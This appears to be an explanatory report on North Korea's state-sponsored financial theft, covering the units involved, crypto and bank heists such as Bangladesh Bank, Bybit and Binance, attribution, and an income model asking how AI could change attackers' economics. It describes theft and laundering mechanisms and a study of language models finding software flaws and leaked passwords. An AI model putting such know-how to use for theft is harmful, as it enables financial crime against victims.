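# State-sponsored financial theft and how AI could change its economics

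## North Korea's thefts: who carries them out, how much they take and how it is known

In state-sponsored financial theft, a government's own hackers steal money for that government to use. North Korea has the longest public record of it. Its hackers started with banks, taking $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh in 2016. Since about 2017 they have mostly targeted companies that hold cryptocurrency, a form of digital money that people can send one another without a bank. On October 29, 2026, thieves took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange (a company where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency). That is about four times the previous record, the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea for both thefts.

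Most of the Binance money left within about 20 minutes. Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, wrote that such speed and automation raise new questions about what AI could add to already sophisticated operations. The answer depends on what currently limits the thieves, which depends on what they steal.

### Keys, wallets and coins

Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read and that many computers keep identical copies of. The entries identify people only by addresses, which are strings of characters. Each address has a secret key, and whoever has the key can move the funds by signing a transfer, which means approving it with the key. After the network has recorded a signed transfer, there is generally no bank or anyone else who can reverse it. A wallet is the software or device that keeps the keys, though people also use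 the word for an address and the funds it holds. To steal cryptocurrency, a thief must either get hold of a key or get whoever holds it to sign the wrong transfer.

An exchange holds coins for millions of customers and has to pay withdrawals at any hour, so it keeps some of the coins in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet and pay out automatically. It keeps the rest in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline and whose transfers often need signatures from several employees. Cold wallets are safer but still vulnerable. Bybit's coins were stolen from a cold wallet, and Binance's from hot ones.

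The type of coin stolen also matters, because some can be frozen. Bitcoin and ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) have no issuer, so no company can cancel them. But companies do issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar. The two involved in the Binance theft were USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. White (2026) explains in *It's always North Korea* that an issuer can blacklist an address so that the stablecoins there can't be moved, and can sometimes destroy them and issue replacements to the victim. According to White, roughly $3 billion of the Binance money was frozen before the thief could use it.

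Some of the trading happens without any company, through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move funds by fixed rules. Trading and lending run by these programs is called decentralized finance (DeFi). One common DeFi service is the bridge, which moves value from one blockchain to another. DeFi contracts are targets for theft because they hold large pools of money. Many DeFi services are also useful to the thieves afterwards because they don't require identification.

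A thief needs anonymity because the ledger is public and anyone can watch the stolen coins move. Laundering means moving and swapping the coins until their origin is hard to trace. A mixer pools deposits from many users and pays out from the pool, which makes it hard to tell who paid whom. In the final step, the cash-out, the thief exchanges the coins for money or goods that a state can use.

### The organizations behind the names

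*The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), is the fullest public account of who carries out the thefts. The team consists of eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea. They created it in October 2024 after a Russian veto ended the mandate of the United Nations (UN) Panel of Experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Much of the team's evidence carries only the label "MSMT Participating State information", so outsiders cannot check it.

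The team reports that most of the DPRK's hacking expertise is in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency, which the UN Security Council put under sanctions in 2016. The Bureau's 110 Research Institute has at least four hacking groups that work largely to raise money, including TraderTraitor, which the FBI blames for Bybit and Binance. In 2016 or 2017, after other units had succeeded against banks, the Bureau formed a specialized unit to steal cryptocurrency. That unit has since become two groups, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore. One of the participating states thinks that Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, probably communicates directly with the hacking units about significant operations.

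Outsiders invented these names, which the DPRK itself does not use, and they apply them loosely, Lazarus Group most of all. According to *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, by the security researcher samczsun, the security firm Novetta first identified the group in 2016 while analyzing the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and the media then applied the name to nearly all North Korean hacking. The monitoring team uses it only for the four groups under the 110 Research Institute. The Japanese National Police Agency's *Alert* on the theft from the exchange DMM Bitcoin, which the agency issued jointly with the FBI and a US Defense Department center, also treats TraderTraitor as part of Lazarus Group, but samczsun lists it as a separate group from the same Bureau. A headline that attributes a theft to Lazarus may therefore mean one team or North Korean hackers in general.

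In *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, the tracing firm TRM Labs blamed a North Korean group other than TraderTraitor for the theft of $285 million from the DeFi platform Drift in April 2026. The Munitions Industry Department, which oversees the missile program, earns money by placing computer programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies. Some North Korean programmers in such jobs have also stolen from their employers.

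### What the money pays for

Nearly all of these units answer to bodies that the UN has sanctioned for their part in the nuclear and missile programs. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team concludes that the proceeds pay for those programs and for the purchases that supply them. It also found DPRK officials using stablecoins in deals involving military equipment and copper, a raw material for munitions. The state can spend stablecoins in such deals without first converting them to ordinary currency.

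The UN Panel of Experts estimated that cryptocurrency hacking brought in about half of North Korea's foreign-currency income, according to the South Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관*. According to White, US officials said in 2023 that cybercrime paid for around 50% of the ballistic missile program. These are shares of different totals, and both rest on guesses at budgets that the DPRK does not publish. Both estimates are also older than the Binance theft. There may be no exact share to find, because a stolen dollar that buys fuel frees another dollar for missiles. *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*, an Associated Press report by Kim and Kim (2026), cites outside experts who say the income helps keep the struggling economy going as well as funding weapons.

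### How much

Two American tracing firms, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, do most of the public counting. The longest series is in TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the Binance theft. Chainalysis released its totals on social media a day later, and *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, gives them in full. Governments also count the thefts, through the monitoring team and the US State Department. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) summarizes the State Department's January statement. For 2024, a year without a record theft, the monitoring team's figure can be compared with those in TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* and in a report on Chainalysis by the news site The Record.

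| Who counts | Period | Stolen by the DPRK | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 2017 to October 30, 2026 | $12.8 billion | 100 incidents; five of them make up $9.1 billion |
| TRM Labs | 2026, to October 30 | $7.4 billion | 85% of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks |
| Chainalysis, in 品傳媒 | 2021 to October 29, 2026 | $13.24 billion | "Suspected" cases; 59% of all reported losses |
| Chainalysis, in White | All years to the end of 2025 | At least $6.75 billion | |
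| US State Department, in Global Sanctions | 2025 | More than $2 billion | |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | January to September 2025 | At least $1.65 billion | About $1.4 billion of it from Bybit |
| Chainalysis, in The Record | 2024 | $1.34 billion | 47 incidents |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | Only cases of high certainty |
| TRM Labs | 2024 | About $0.8 billion | Only cases of moderate or higher confidence |

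The five largest thefts in TRM Labs' count brought in most of the money. They hit Binance, Bybit, Ronin (the network of the online game Axie Infinity, which lost about $620 million in 2022), the exchange Bitget ($388 million in September 2026) and DMM Bitcoin (48.2 billion yen in 2024). The Binance theft alone accounts for half of the total stolen since 2017. The other 95 incidents average about $39 million each. In April 2026 TRM saw the same pattern on a smaller scale, when two attacks made up 3% of the year's incidents and 76% of the stolen value. The firm wrote then that North Korea was choosing richer targets rather than attacking more often.

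The average loss per suspected North Korean attack, as calculated by Chainalysis, rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026 because of one theft, the $6.4 billion taken from Binance. 品傳媒 noted that the reports did not make clear whether the data include Binance, but they must. Chainalysis had counted $6.75 billion for all years up to 2025, and no other thefts of 2026 come near to filling the gap between that and $13.24 billion. With a theft as large as Binance's, the year's average could be as low as $186 million only if there were also dozens of much smaller thefts. If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is close to TRM's $7.4 billion, there were about 40 attacks, and the average without Binance was less than $30 million, below the figure for 2021.

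The DPRK's income from theft therefore swings from year to year with one or two successes. Low takings in 2027 would be weak evidence that its hackers had got worse. The totals measure victims' losses, which are larger than what reaches the state because issuers freeze part of the money and launderers take a cut.

The counts differ for several reasons, of which coin prices matter least. Prices change by the hour, so the dollar figure depends on when the coins are valued: Binance gave about $6.3 billion, TRM $6.36 billion and Chainalysis $6.4 billion. Starting dates also differ, but they can't explain why TRM's total is smaller than Chainalysis's, since TRM's count begins four years earlier. Most of the gap must come from which thefts each counter attributes to the DPRK. Up to the end of 2025, TRM counts $5.4 billion and Chainalysis $6.75 billion, a difference almost as large as the Bybit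 theft. Caution alone doesn't explain the different attributions. For 2024, the monitoring team included only cases of high certainty, yet its total was one and a half times TRM's, which includes cases of moderate confidence. The team's member states may know of thefts, or of evidence, that TRM does not.

These figures all count only known thefts. White thinks the real figure is likely higher, and the monitoring team says it left out other 2024 thefts that the DPRK may have carried out.

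### How investigators decide who did it

In the first hours after a theft, analysts rely almost entirely on tracing funds to identify who did it. An attacker needs some cryptocurrency beforehand to pay the network's fees, and analysts look at where it came from. In the theft of $292 million from the DeFi platform KelpDAO in April 2026, TRM Labs traced some of the starting funds back to 2018 and to a wallet belonging to Wu Huihui, a Chinese broker whom US prosecutors indicted in 2023 for laundering money from Lazarus thefts. Other starting funds came more directly from an earlier TraderTraitor theft. Analysts also track where the stolen funds go, because launderers reuse addresses and repeat their methods.

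The Binance attacker had hidden the starting funds with a mixer, so attribution relied more on how the money moved afterwards. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) bases its assessment on what the firm saw on the blockchains in the hours after the theft. The Binance money mingled with money stolen from Bitget, a theft investigators had already attributed to the DPRK. TRM named TraderTraitor the same evening, "with high confidence", according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Elliptic, a third tracing firm, agreed. Binance declined to name anyone. The firms compete, so their agreement is some added evidence, but they were reading the same ledgers and looking for the same signs.

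The victims' computers also provide evidence, but more slowly. Hackers reuse code and occasionally leave a signature. According to the monitoring team, one of the four Lazarus groups habitually wrote the word "Jeus" into its malware. Investigators may find less at Binance, whose chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the attacker's tools destroyed themselves and their traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

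Indictments link attacks to specific people and offices more closely than other sources do. In 2018 US prosecutors charged the programmer Park Jin Hyok over several attacks, and the monitoring team connects the front company in that case, Chosun Expo, with the Reconnaissance General Bureau. But an indictment is only a charge, and no court will test it if the accused stays in North Korea. FBI statements give less detail but carry more authority. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes the FBI's October 31 statement that the DPRK "was responsible for the theft of more than $6 billion". The FBI also published a list of addresses for the industry to block. It can draw on intelligence that tracing firms never see, which readers have to take on trust.

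The quick attribution of thefts to the DPRK is somewhat circular, because each theft blamed on it makes the next one easier to blame on it. When Bybit was robbed, samczsun was in the volunteer group that responded, and recalls that naming the culprit was easy because only one known attacker had ever stolen billions from exchanges. White called the DPRK "very likely" in the Binance case before the tracing firms had commented. Such guesses are reasonable, and later evidence supported the one about Bybit, but a capable newcomer who copied the DPRK's habits might go unrecognized for a while. Even after naming the country, samczsun's group could not readily tell which North Korean team was responsible, and for days it was wrong about how the thieves had got in.

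Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, described another weakness of tracing to Greig. He believes TraderTraitor hands the loot to Chinese launderers almost at once, for a lump sum or a percentage, so people who think they are watching North Korea move money "are actually just watching Chinese launderers at work." If he is right, the mingling of the Binance and Bitget money is weaker evidence that the same group stole both, because the same launderers could have bought the two hauls from different clients. Starting funds are better evidence because they date from before the theft, although in the KelpDAO case even that trail led partly to a broker. A ledger also doesn't show who ordered the theft or what price the launderers paid, so it cannot show how much the DPRK earned.

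The firms also have a commercial interest in their findings. Chainalysis, which contributed to the monitoring team's report, helps government agencies seize illicit funds and helps cryptocurrency companies comply with the law, according to Fortune (2025). TRM ends its April 2026 analysis by advising exchanges to screen deposits with its products and to join its alert network, which Binance had already joined. Large totals and quick attributions help such businesses, but a mistake in a case this prominent would hurt them, and rivals can check the public part of their work. The commercial interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the reported totals than to doubt that North Korea was responsible.

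The DPRK denies the Binance theft. Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official and the leader's sister, called the FBI's finding "a trite provocation", according to Kim and Kim. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) reports her complaint that the United States "blindly" blames her country whenever a large cyber incident occurs. Her statement, as the two agencies report it, names no other culprit and does not dispute any of the tracing. The DPRK has denied most of the attacks that other governments have attributed to it and would presumably have denied this one whether or not its hackers did it, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

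## From central-bank transfers to cryptocurrency

In February 2016, North Korean hackers used a payment terminal at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to try to send themselves nearly $1 billion. They got $81 million. The investigations and lawsuits that followed make this the best-documented North Korean case, and they show where the remaining transfers were stopped.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

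Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps most of its foreign reserves in dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). To make a payment, it sends the New York Fed an order over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. SWIFT carries only messages, so the money has to move separately between accounts. If the recipient's bank has no account at the New York Fed, the payment must go through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks and forwards their payments. A transfer from Dhaka to Manila therefore passes through at least three institutions after Bangladesh Bank, and any of them can delay it.

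The hackers who stole from Bangladesh Bank took sixteen months to reach the system that handled its SWIFT messages. Shields (2018), in *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI affidavit behind the first US charges against Park Jin Hyok, dates their earliest research on Bangladeshi banks to October 2014. They were inside Bangladesh Bank's network by March 2015 and reached the SWIFT system on January 29, 2016, six days before the theft. One of them tried to log in to that system with the name of a South American currency exchange, which Shields takes for a mistake by people who were running several intrusions at once.

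The hackers logged in on the evening of Thursday, February 4, when Dhaka's offices had closed for the Friday and Saturday weekend. According to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) in its suit against the Philippine bank that received the money, they sent 36 payment orders in about an hour and a half. The New York Fed paid one and rejected the other 35 because they lacked the name of a correspondent bank. The hackers filled in the names and sent 34 again, apparently forgetting one. The New York Fed paid four of those and blocked 30. A Reuters report, *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016), counts 35 orders and puts all five payments in the second round. In both accounts, five payments worth $101 million went out.

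Every order had passed SWIFT's authentication, since each came from the real terminal. The New York Fed blocked most of the money, 30 orders worth about $850 million, because its screening had flagged them for sanctions review. Its staff suspected fraud only afterwards. Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Theft* reported that the New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, told a member of Congress that it had no measures "designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer".

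The payments that went through looked odd as well. Four were to private individuals, whom Bangladesh's central bank rarely pays, and the same names appeared on some of the blocked orders, a source close to the bank told Reuters. The New York Fed marked the five for "due diligence review" only after clearing them, according to Fortune (2016). On February 4 and 5, its staff asked Bangladesh Bank what the payments were for, but it was night in Dhaka and then the weekend, and the hackers had disabled a printer that normally recorded each order. In The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*, the New York Fed denied that it had asked for confirmation and then paid without waiting for it. Nearly all of these orders had a formatting error at first, but the New York Fed said it asks central banks to reconfirm an order only if a serious formatting error or a manual review gives it a reason.

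Of the $101 million, $20 million went to Sri Lanka. Staff at the receiving bank noticed the unusual size of the payment and the name of the payee, the "Shalika Fundation", and sent the money back.

The other $81 million reached Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila on Friday, February 5. It went into four accounts that someone had opened nine months earlier, using forged driver's licenses, for people who did not exist. About $23 million left the accounts that afternoon. RCBC employees found the activity suspicious and the bank put a hold on the accounts in the early evening, but a senior executive ordered the hold lifted about 45 minutes later, according to Bangladesh Bank. The remaining $58 million stayed in the accounts through the weekend and Monday, which was a holiday in the Philippines.

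Officials in Dhaka knew by Saturday that something was wrong. They called the New York Fed on a number from its website, reached nobody, and sent four emails and a fax, according to an internal document described in Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*. On Monday, with their SWIFT system working again, they asked RCBC to stop the payments or freeze the accounts. RCBC had logged off SWIFT on Sunday and saw the messages at 9:11 on Tuesday morning. The $58 million left the accounts between 10:24 and 11:37. RCBC froze the accounts at about 3:30 p.m., when they held $68,336.

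Bangladesh Bank alleges that someone at RCBC logged off deliberately, though a bank closed for a holiday weekend might have logged off anyway. RCBC called the stop-payment orders "vague" (Rodriguez and Punzalan, 2016, *RCBC*), but their text, printed in Inquirer's *Dhaka bank sent 3 urgent messages* (2016), seems clear enough. Bangladesh Bank described "a doubtful transaction" and asked RCBC to freeze the beneficiary's account. The Philippine central bank later fined RCBC one billion pesos, about $20 million.

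A remittance company turned nearly all the money into pesos. Bangladesh Bank traced about $29 million to chips at one Manila casino, $21 million to a company that ran gambling at another, and $31 million to deliveries of cash. Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not yet cover casinos. A group of gamblers played the chips at the first casino for five weeks, until it ended the games and confiscated what remained, worth a little over $2 million. What happened to the rest of the money is poorly documented, and witnesses before a Philippine Senate committee disagreed by about $17 million over how much cash had changed hands.

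One of the casino operators returned $15 million, which left the thieves and their partners with at most about $66 million, or 7% of what they had tried to take. No public document shows how much of that reached North Korea. Sanctions shut North Koreans out of international banking, so they needed partners to move the money through Manila, and those partners presumably took a share.

Lawyers have been trying to recover the rest for a decade. Bangladesh Bank's case against RCBC continues in a New York state court, according to InsiderPH's *RCBC appeal denied*. In September 2025 a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC (The Financial Express, *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank*, 2025). Bangladesh's own criminal case has moved more slowly. A draft charge sheet names 64 people, including a former central bank governor, according to Naya Diganta's *আতিউরসহ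 অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন*. In November 2026 the investigators missed the deadline for their report for the hundredth time, according to bdnews24 (2026).

### Other banks and the cash machines

In 2021 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Park and two other North Korean programmers. It covers a series of attempted bank thefts from 2015 to 2019 that relied on fraudulent SWIFT messages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks*. The banks were in Africa, Bangladesh, Malta, Mexico, Taiwan and Vietnam, and the hackers tried to take over $1.2 billion in all. The attempt on Bangladesh Bank accounts for most of that sum. The others total perhaps $250 million, including $100 million from a single African bank, a figure PYMNTS's *North Korean Hackers Paid Using A Bitcoin Wallet* takes from the 2018 affidavit.

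These attempts seem to have earned little. The hackers got into a bank in the Philippines but made no fraudulent transfer. Shields writes that some other banks detected the intrusion before any money moved, while others eventually reversed the transfers. Prosecutors gave no total for what the hackers kept. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Indicts North Korean Hackers in Theft of $200 Million* (2021) puts it at roughly $200 million from banks and other victims. The five thefts for which the US documents give an amount add up to $199 million, which may be where the figure comes from. Of that, $81 million came from Bangladesh Bank and $6.1 million from BankIslami in Pakistan. The other $112 million came from three companies that dealt in cryptocurrency. The bank total is probably too low, since it includes nothing for the Maltese bank, whose money at least two launderers conspired to clean. Even so,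 the hackers had apparently earned more from a few cryptocurrency thefts than from attempts to transfer more than $1 billion out of banks.

The BankIslami theft in October 2018 used a scheme that the US government calls FASTCash, in which hackers make a bank's own systems approve cash-machine withdrawals that they should refuse, and accomplices collect the cash. No correspondent bank handles the money, and nobody can recall the cash once it has been withdrawn. But the scale is limited because each machine holds a limited amount of cash and somebody has to collect it in person. A Canadian-American who agreed to plead guilty to money laundering had organized crews in the United States and Canada to launder the proceeds from BankIslami and from a bank in India. The crews handled millions of dollars, far less than the sums in the SWIFT orders.

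### What cryptocurrency changed

Hackers therefore needed more than technical access to a bank. At Bangladesh Bank they could write any payment order they liked, but how much they got still depended on whether other institutions would pass the money on and whether anyone could turn it into cash before it was frozen. At the other banks, too, the hackers often lost the money after breaking in.

A cryptocurrency theft skips most of those institutions. The transfer settles in minutes and is generally irreversible, but Fedwire, which carried the stolen dollars out of the New York Fed, is also close to instant, and its payments are often final. Bangladesh Bank had a chance to recover the money because it was still in accounts at a bank, which could freeze them, whereas stolen coins go to an address that the thief controls. The thief doesn't have to forge a license, befriend a branch manager or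 open accounts nine months ahead. No clerk reads the payee's name, and sanctions do not stop anyone from holding a key. The network never closes, so thieves can't use a weekend to delay the response, but hot wallets also pay out at any hour.

The targets are also bigger. The 2016 orders came to nearly $1 billion, about two-thirds of Bangladesh Bank's average balance in its New York account. Binance lost more than six times as much. The advantage was already visible in December 2017, when the hackers took $75 million from one Slovenian cryptocurrency company, nearly as much as their largest bank theft brought in.

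Sabin notes that attacks on cryptocurrency exchanges tend to leave more of a trail than other thefts, which is a disadvantage for the thieves. In Manila, the stolen money was converted into casino chips and cash, and even a parliamentary inquiry could not establish who had received what. With cryptocurrency, a public ledger permanently records every transfer, so investigators can follow the coins until they reach a company that can stop them. After thieves stole $11.8 million from a New York financial services company in August 2020, US authorities obtained warrants to seize about $1.9 million of it at two exchanges.

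So thefts can still be partly reversed, but later and by different companies. Banks stopped or returned more than 90% of the Bangladesh money, most of it before it left New York. Issuers and exchanges froze about half of the Binance money, after the thieves had it. These are only two cases, and the frozen share of the Binance money may still change, but the amount that escaped the first freezes there was about 40 times the $81 million from the Bangladesh theft.

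### Banks since 2019

The Maltese theft of February 2019 is the latest bank case that the Justice Department names, and there appears to be no public attribution of a large bank theft to North Korea since. This is only moderately good evidence that the hackers have stopped targeting banks. Prosecutors filed the indictment in December 2020, so it can't cover later thefts, and the tracing firms whose totals now dominate the subject count only cryptocurrency. A bank that catches a fraudulent transfer in time also has little reason to announce it. Small or failed attempts could easily have continued without becoming public, though a loss as large as Bangladesh Bank's would be hard to hide.

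The usual explanation, which Sabin gives in part, is that cryptocurrency is easier to move and launder across borders. Banks may also have become harder to rob. Within months of the Bangladesh theft, SWIFT was planning a program to improve security and pressing banks to share more information, and in 2017 the Philippine Congress extended the money-laundering law to casinos. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered, but the timing better fits the first explanation. The hackers had been failing at most banks since 2015 and kept trying, so failure alone does not explain why they would stop. They also kept attacking banks for more than a year after the Slovenian theft, which suggests they moved gradually toward what paid better. If that is right, banks are safer partly because the hackers turned to exchanges, and better freezing of stolen coins could lead some of them to return to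 banks.

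## What limits the income from theft

The hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank and their partners kept at most 7% of what they had tried to take. Cryptocurrency thieves keep more, but they too earn less than their victims lose. A simple formula separates the places where the money goes missing:

Net income per year = N × p × V × (1 − f) × (1 − c) − K

N is the number of serious attempts in a year, those in which a team puts sustained work into a target it has chosen. The chance that an attempt succeeds is p, and V is the average sum taken in a successful attempt. Multiplying these three gives the victims' losses, which the tracing firms count. The frozen share, f, is the part that issuers, exchanges or authorities block before the thief can use it. Of what remains, the thief loses a share c to launderers' fees and bad prices when converting the coins. K is the cost of people, equipment and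 servers, which the state pays whether or not any theft succeeds.

The formula is an accounting tool that can help explain why income rises or falls. Several of its terms are guesses, and it is far too crude for finding anyone's best strategy.

### A worked example

TRM Labs counts 100 thefts worth $12.8 billion in just under ten years, or about ten successes a year averaging $128 million each. Nobody outside North Korea can separate the number of attempts (N) from the success rate (p), because failed attempts rarely become public. Ten successes could come from 20 attempts or from 500. Counts of successes also differ by source. *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (38 North, 2026) reports that the UN Panel of Experts found 58 attacks worth about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023, or about eight a year averaging $52 million each. Chainalysis counted 47 in 2024 alone, averaging $29 million each. Including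 more small thefts raises the count and lowers the average, so the annual total varies less than either.

The Binance theft gives a high value for f. TRM put the frozen sum at nearly $2.7 billion the day after the theft, and The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reported more than $2.7 billion two weeks later. The latest official figure, from the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), is more than $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned by November 23. These sums are 42% to 46% of what the thieves took, and 44% is a fair middle value. For Bybit, public reports put the frozen share at roughly 3%. A thief who faced Bybit's freezes instead of Binance's would keep 97% instead of 56%, or about 1.7 times as much.

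The value of c is much less certain. In one conversion after the Binance theft, the thieves turned $325 million of USDT into about $285 million of ether, a loss of just over 12%, according to the newsletter of crypto research regulation lab (2026), *Binance's $6.4 billion hack*. That is a reasonable low value, since it covers a single step and no launderer's fee. A high value comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated in 2022 that North Korea got only a third of the coins' value in some transactions (Reuters, *Crypto crash threatens North Korea's stolen funds*, 2022). "You're not going to get fair market value," said Aaron Arnold of the London think tank RUSI, comparing the coins to a stolen Van Gogh. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a more recent RUSI study based on 25 interviews, found that outside launderers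 sometimes buy the coins at a discount, but it gives no rate.

K is the hardest term to estimate. South Korean estimates of North Korea's whole cyber workforce run to about 8,400 people, many of whom are spies or do other work that brings in no stolen money. There seems to be no solid public figure for what each of them costs the state, but we can calculate how much they would have to cost for K to matter as much as freezing does. The table applies each combination of f and c to yearly losses of $1.28 billion (ten thefts of $128 million). Its last column shows the yearly cost per person at which halving K would save as much as the fall in f would bring in.

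| Share lost to launderers and conversion (c) | Kept at f = 44%, before costs | Kept at f = 3%, before costs | Gain | Cost per person for an equal saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $631 million | $1,093 million | $462 million | $110,000 |
| One third | $478 million | $828 million | $350 million | $83,000 |
| Two thirds | $239 million | $414 million | $175 million | $42,000 |

Even in the last row, all 8,400 people would have to work on theft and cost $42,000 a year each. Salaries in North Korea are surely far lower. The main doubt is whether pay is the right measure, because the state also gives up the salary that a good hacker could have earned for it in a remote job at a foreign company. For the most skilled people that salary could exceed $42,000, but they are probably a small part of the 8,400.

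If AI made hackers cheaper, the savings would therefore add little to North Korea's income. AI would matter more if the people it freed made more attempts, which would raise N, or better ones, which would raise p. The uncertainty about c is also larger than the effect of freezing. A thief who moved from the worst rate in the table to the best would keep 2.6 times as much.

### Why averages mislead

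Almost no actual year matches the worked example, because the income is concentrated in a few large thefts. TRM's five largest thefts, worth $9.1 billion together, all fell in 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The remaining 95 together brought in about $370 million a year, less than a third of the $1.28 billion in the example. Cryptocurrency theft in general is similarly concentrated. Fortune reported that Chainalysis found three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of all cryptocurrency stolen in 2025.

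Simple averages can also give wrong results in the formula, because the frozen share and c both have to be weighted by the amount of money, not by the number of thefts. Suppose a group steals $30 million in one theft and loses none of it to freezing, then steals $6 billion in another and loses 44%. The simple average of the two frozen shares is 22%, which would leave the group with $4.7 billion, but it actually keeps $3.4 billion.

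The terms also affect one another. In CoinDesk's *How North Korea Launders Billions in Stolen Crypto* (2025), Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that the Bybit haul was so big that it was difficult to launder. If that holds generally, a rise in V raises c, and a theft ten times as large yields less than ten times the income. Similarly, the thieves took the 12% loss on the Binance conversion to get out of a coin that its issuer could freeze, accepting a higher c to get a lower f. The formula's result for a change in one term is therefore best read as a limit on what that change could do by itself.

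The formula also has no term for time. According to one tracing firm cited by 38 North, North Korea in 2022 still held $170 million in stolen coins that it had not laundered, some of them from 2017. The value of such coins moves with the market, and Reuters reported in June 2022 that a crash in prices had threatened the value of the stolen funds. On the day after the Binance theft, TRM found that the thieves held $2.4 billion in coins that no issuer could freeze. A 10% change in price would raise or lower the value of those coins by $240 million.

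### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most people on the internet have weak defenses, yet in most years nothing much happens to them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) attributes this to the attacker's costs. An attacker who targets many people has to make a profit on average across all of them, including the many who yield nothing. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might open the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million dogs would cost more than those accounts would bring in. Many weaknesses go unexploited for this reason, so a fall in the attacker's costs can lead to new attacks even if nobody's defenses get worse.

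Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models could cause such a fall. They value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to use it. Because that cost comes first, attackers have made money either from a generic attack on millions of people or from long work on one rich target, such as a bank. Software with a few thousand users attracts neither kind of attacker, because it is easier to break than a program with ten million users, but not a thousand times easier.

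To test whether models change this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported possible flaws in 54, for a total of $270 in model fees. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. They judged the attack still too expensive to be worthwhile, but expected falling prices to change that. They noted that the price of reaching a given level of performance had already dropped a hundredfold between two OpenAI models. In another test, on half a million old emails from the energy company Enron, a model found twice as many passwords as a conventional scanning tool, at 40 to 70 times the cost.

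Carlini and colleagues expected little of this to help states. They wrote that governments "already have all the resource they could need" and that the models of the time were worse than human experts at finding and using flaws. The second reason described the models of early 2025 and no longer holds. The first applies only partly to North Korea. Its large thefts are attacks in depth, which cost little to prepare compared with what they bring in. If 100 people had worked on the Bybit theft for two years at $50,000 a year each (invented and probably high numbers), they would have cost $10 million, under 1% of what they took. More money would hardly have made that theft more attractive. But a state with plenty of money for each operation can still have too few people skilled enough to carry it out.

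Breadth may matter more to North Korea than its record thefts suggest. On November 12, 2026, the FBI blamed it for the FaceStealer campaign, which took more than $400 million over 18 months by deceiving people in fake video meetings. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that investigators found over 900 webcam recordings of victims. The hackers wrote to new targets from earlier victims' accounts and used the old chat histories to tailor their messages. This is close to the combination of breadth and depth that Carlini and colleagues predicted, although in Greig's account AI supplied only some of the fake videos. The campaign brought in about $270 million a year, compared with $370 million from TRM's 95 smaller thefts. N is hard to pin down here, since FaceStealer could be counted as one attempt or as several hundred.

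Forecasts of this kind warrant caution. *Economics*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, notes that patterns of cybercrime changed very little through the 2010s, even though phones replaced laptops and companies moved their servers to the cloud. Anderson's explanation is that people change their behavior when their incentives change, and new technology often doesn't change them. North Korea's move from banks to cryptocurrency fits this explanation, because cryptocurrency changed how much a theft paid.

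### How a state differs from a criminal gang

North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts are larger on average than other hackers'. In 2024 it carried out 16% of cryptocurrency hacks and took 61% of the money stolen, according to Chainalysis figures reproduced by 38 North. That works out to $29 million per North Korean hack and about $3.5 million per hack by anyone else. Part of the gap may come from attribution, since investigators put more work into large thefts and may never identify the culprit in small ones, but this is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

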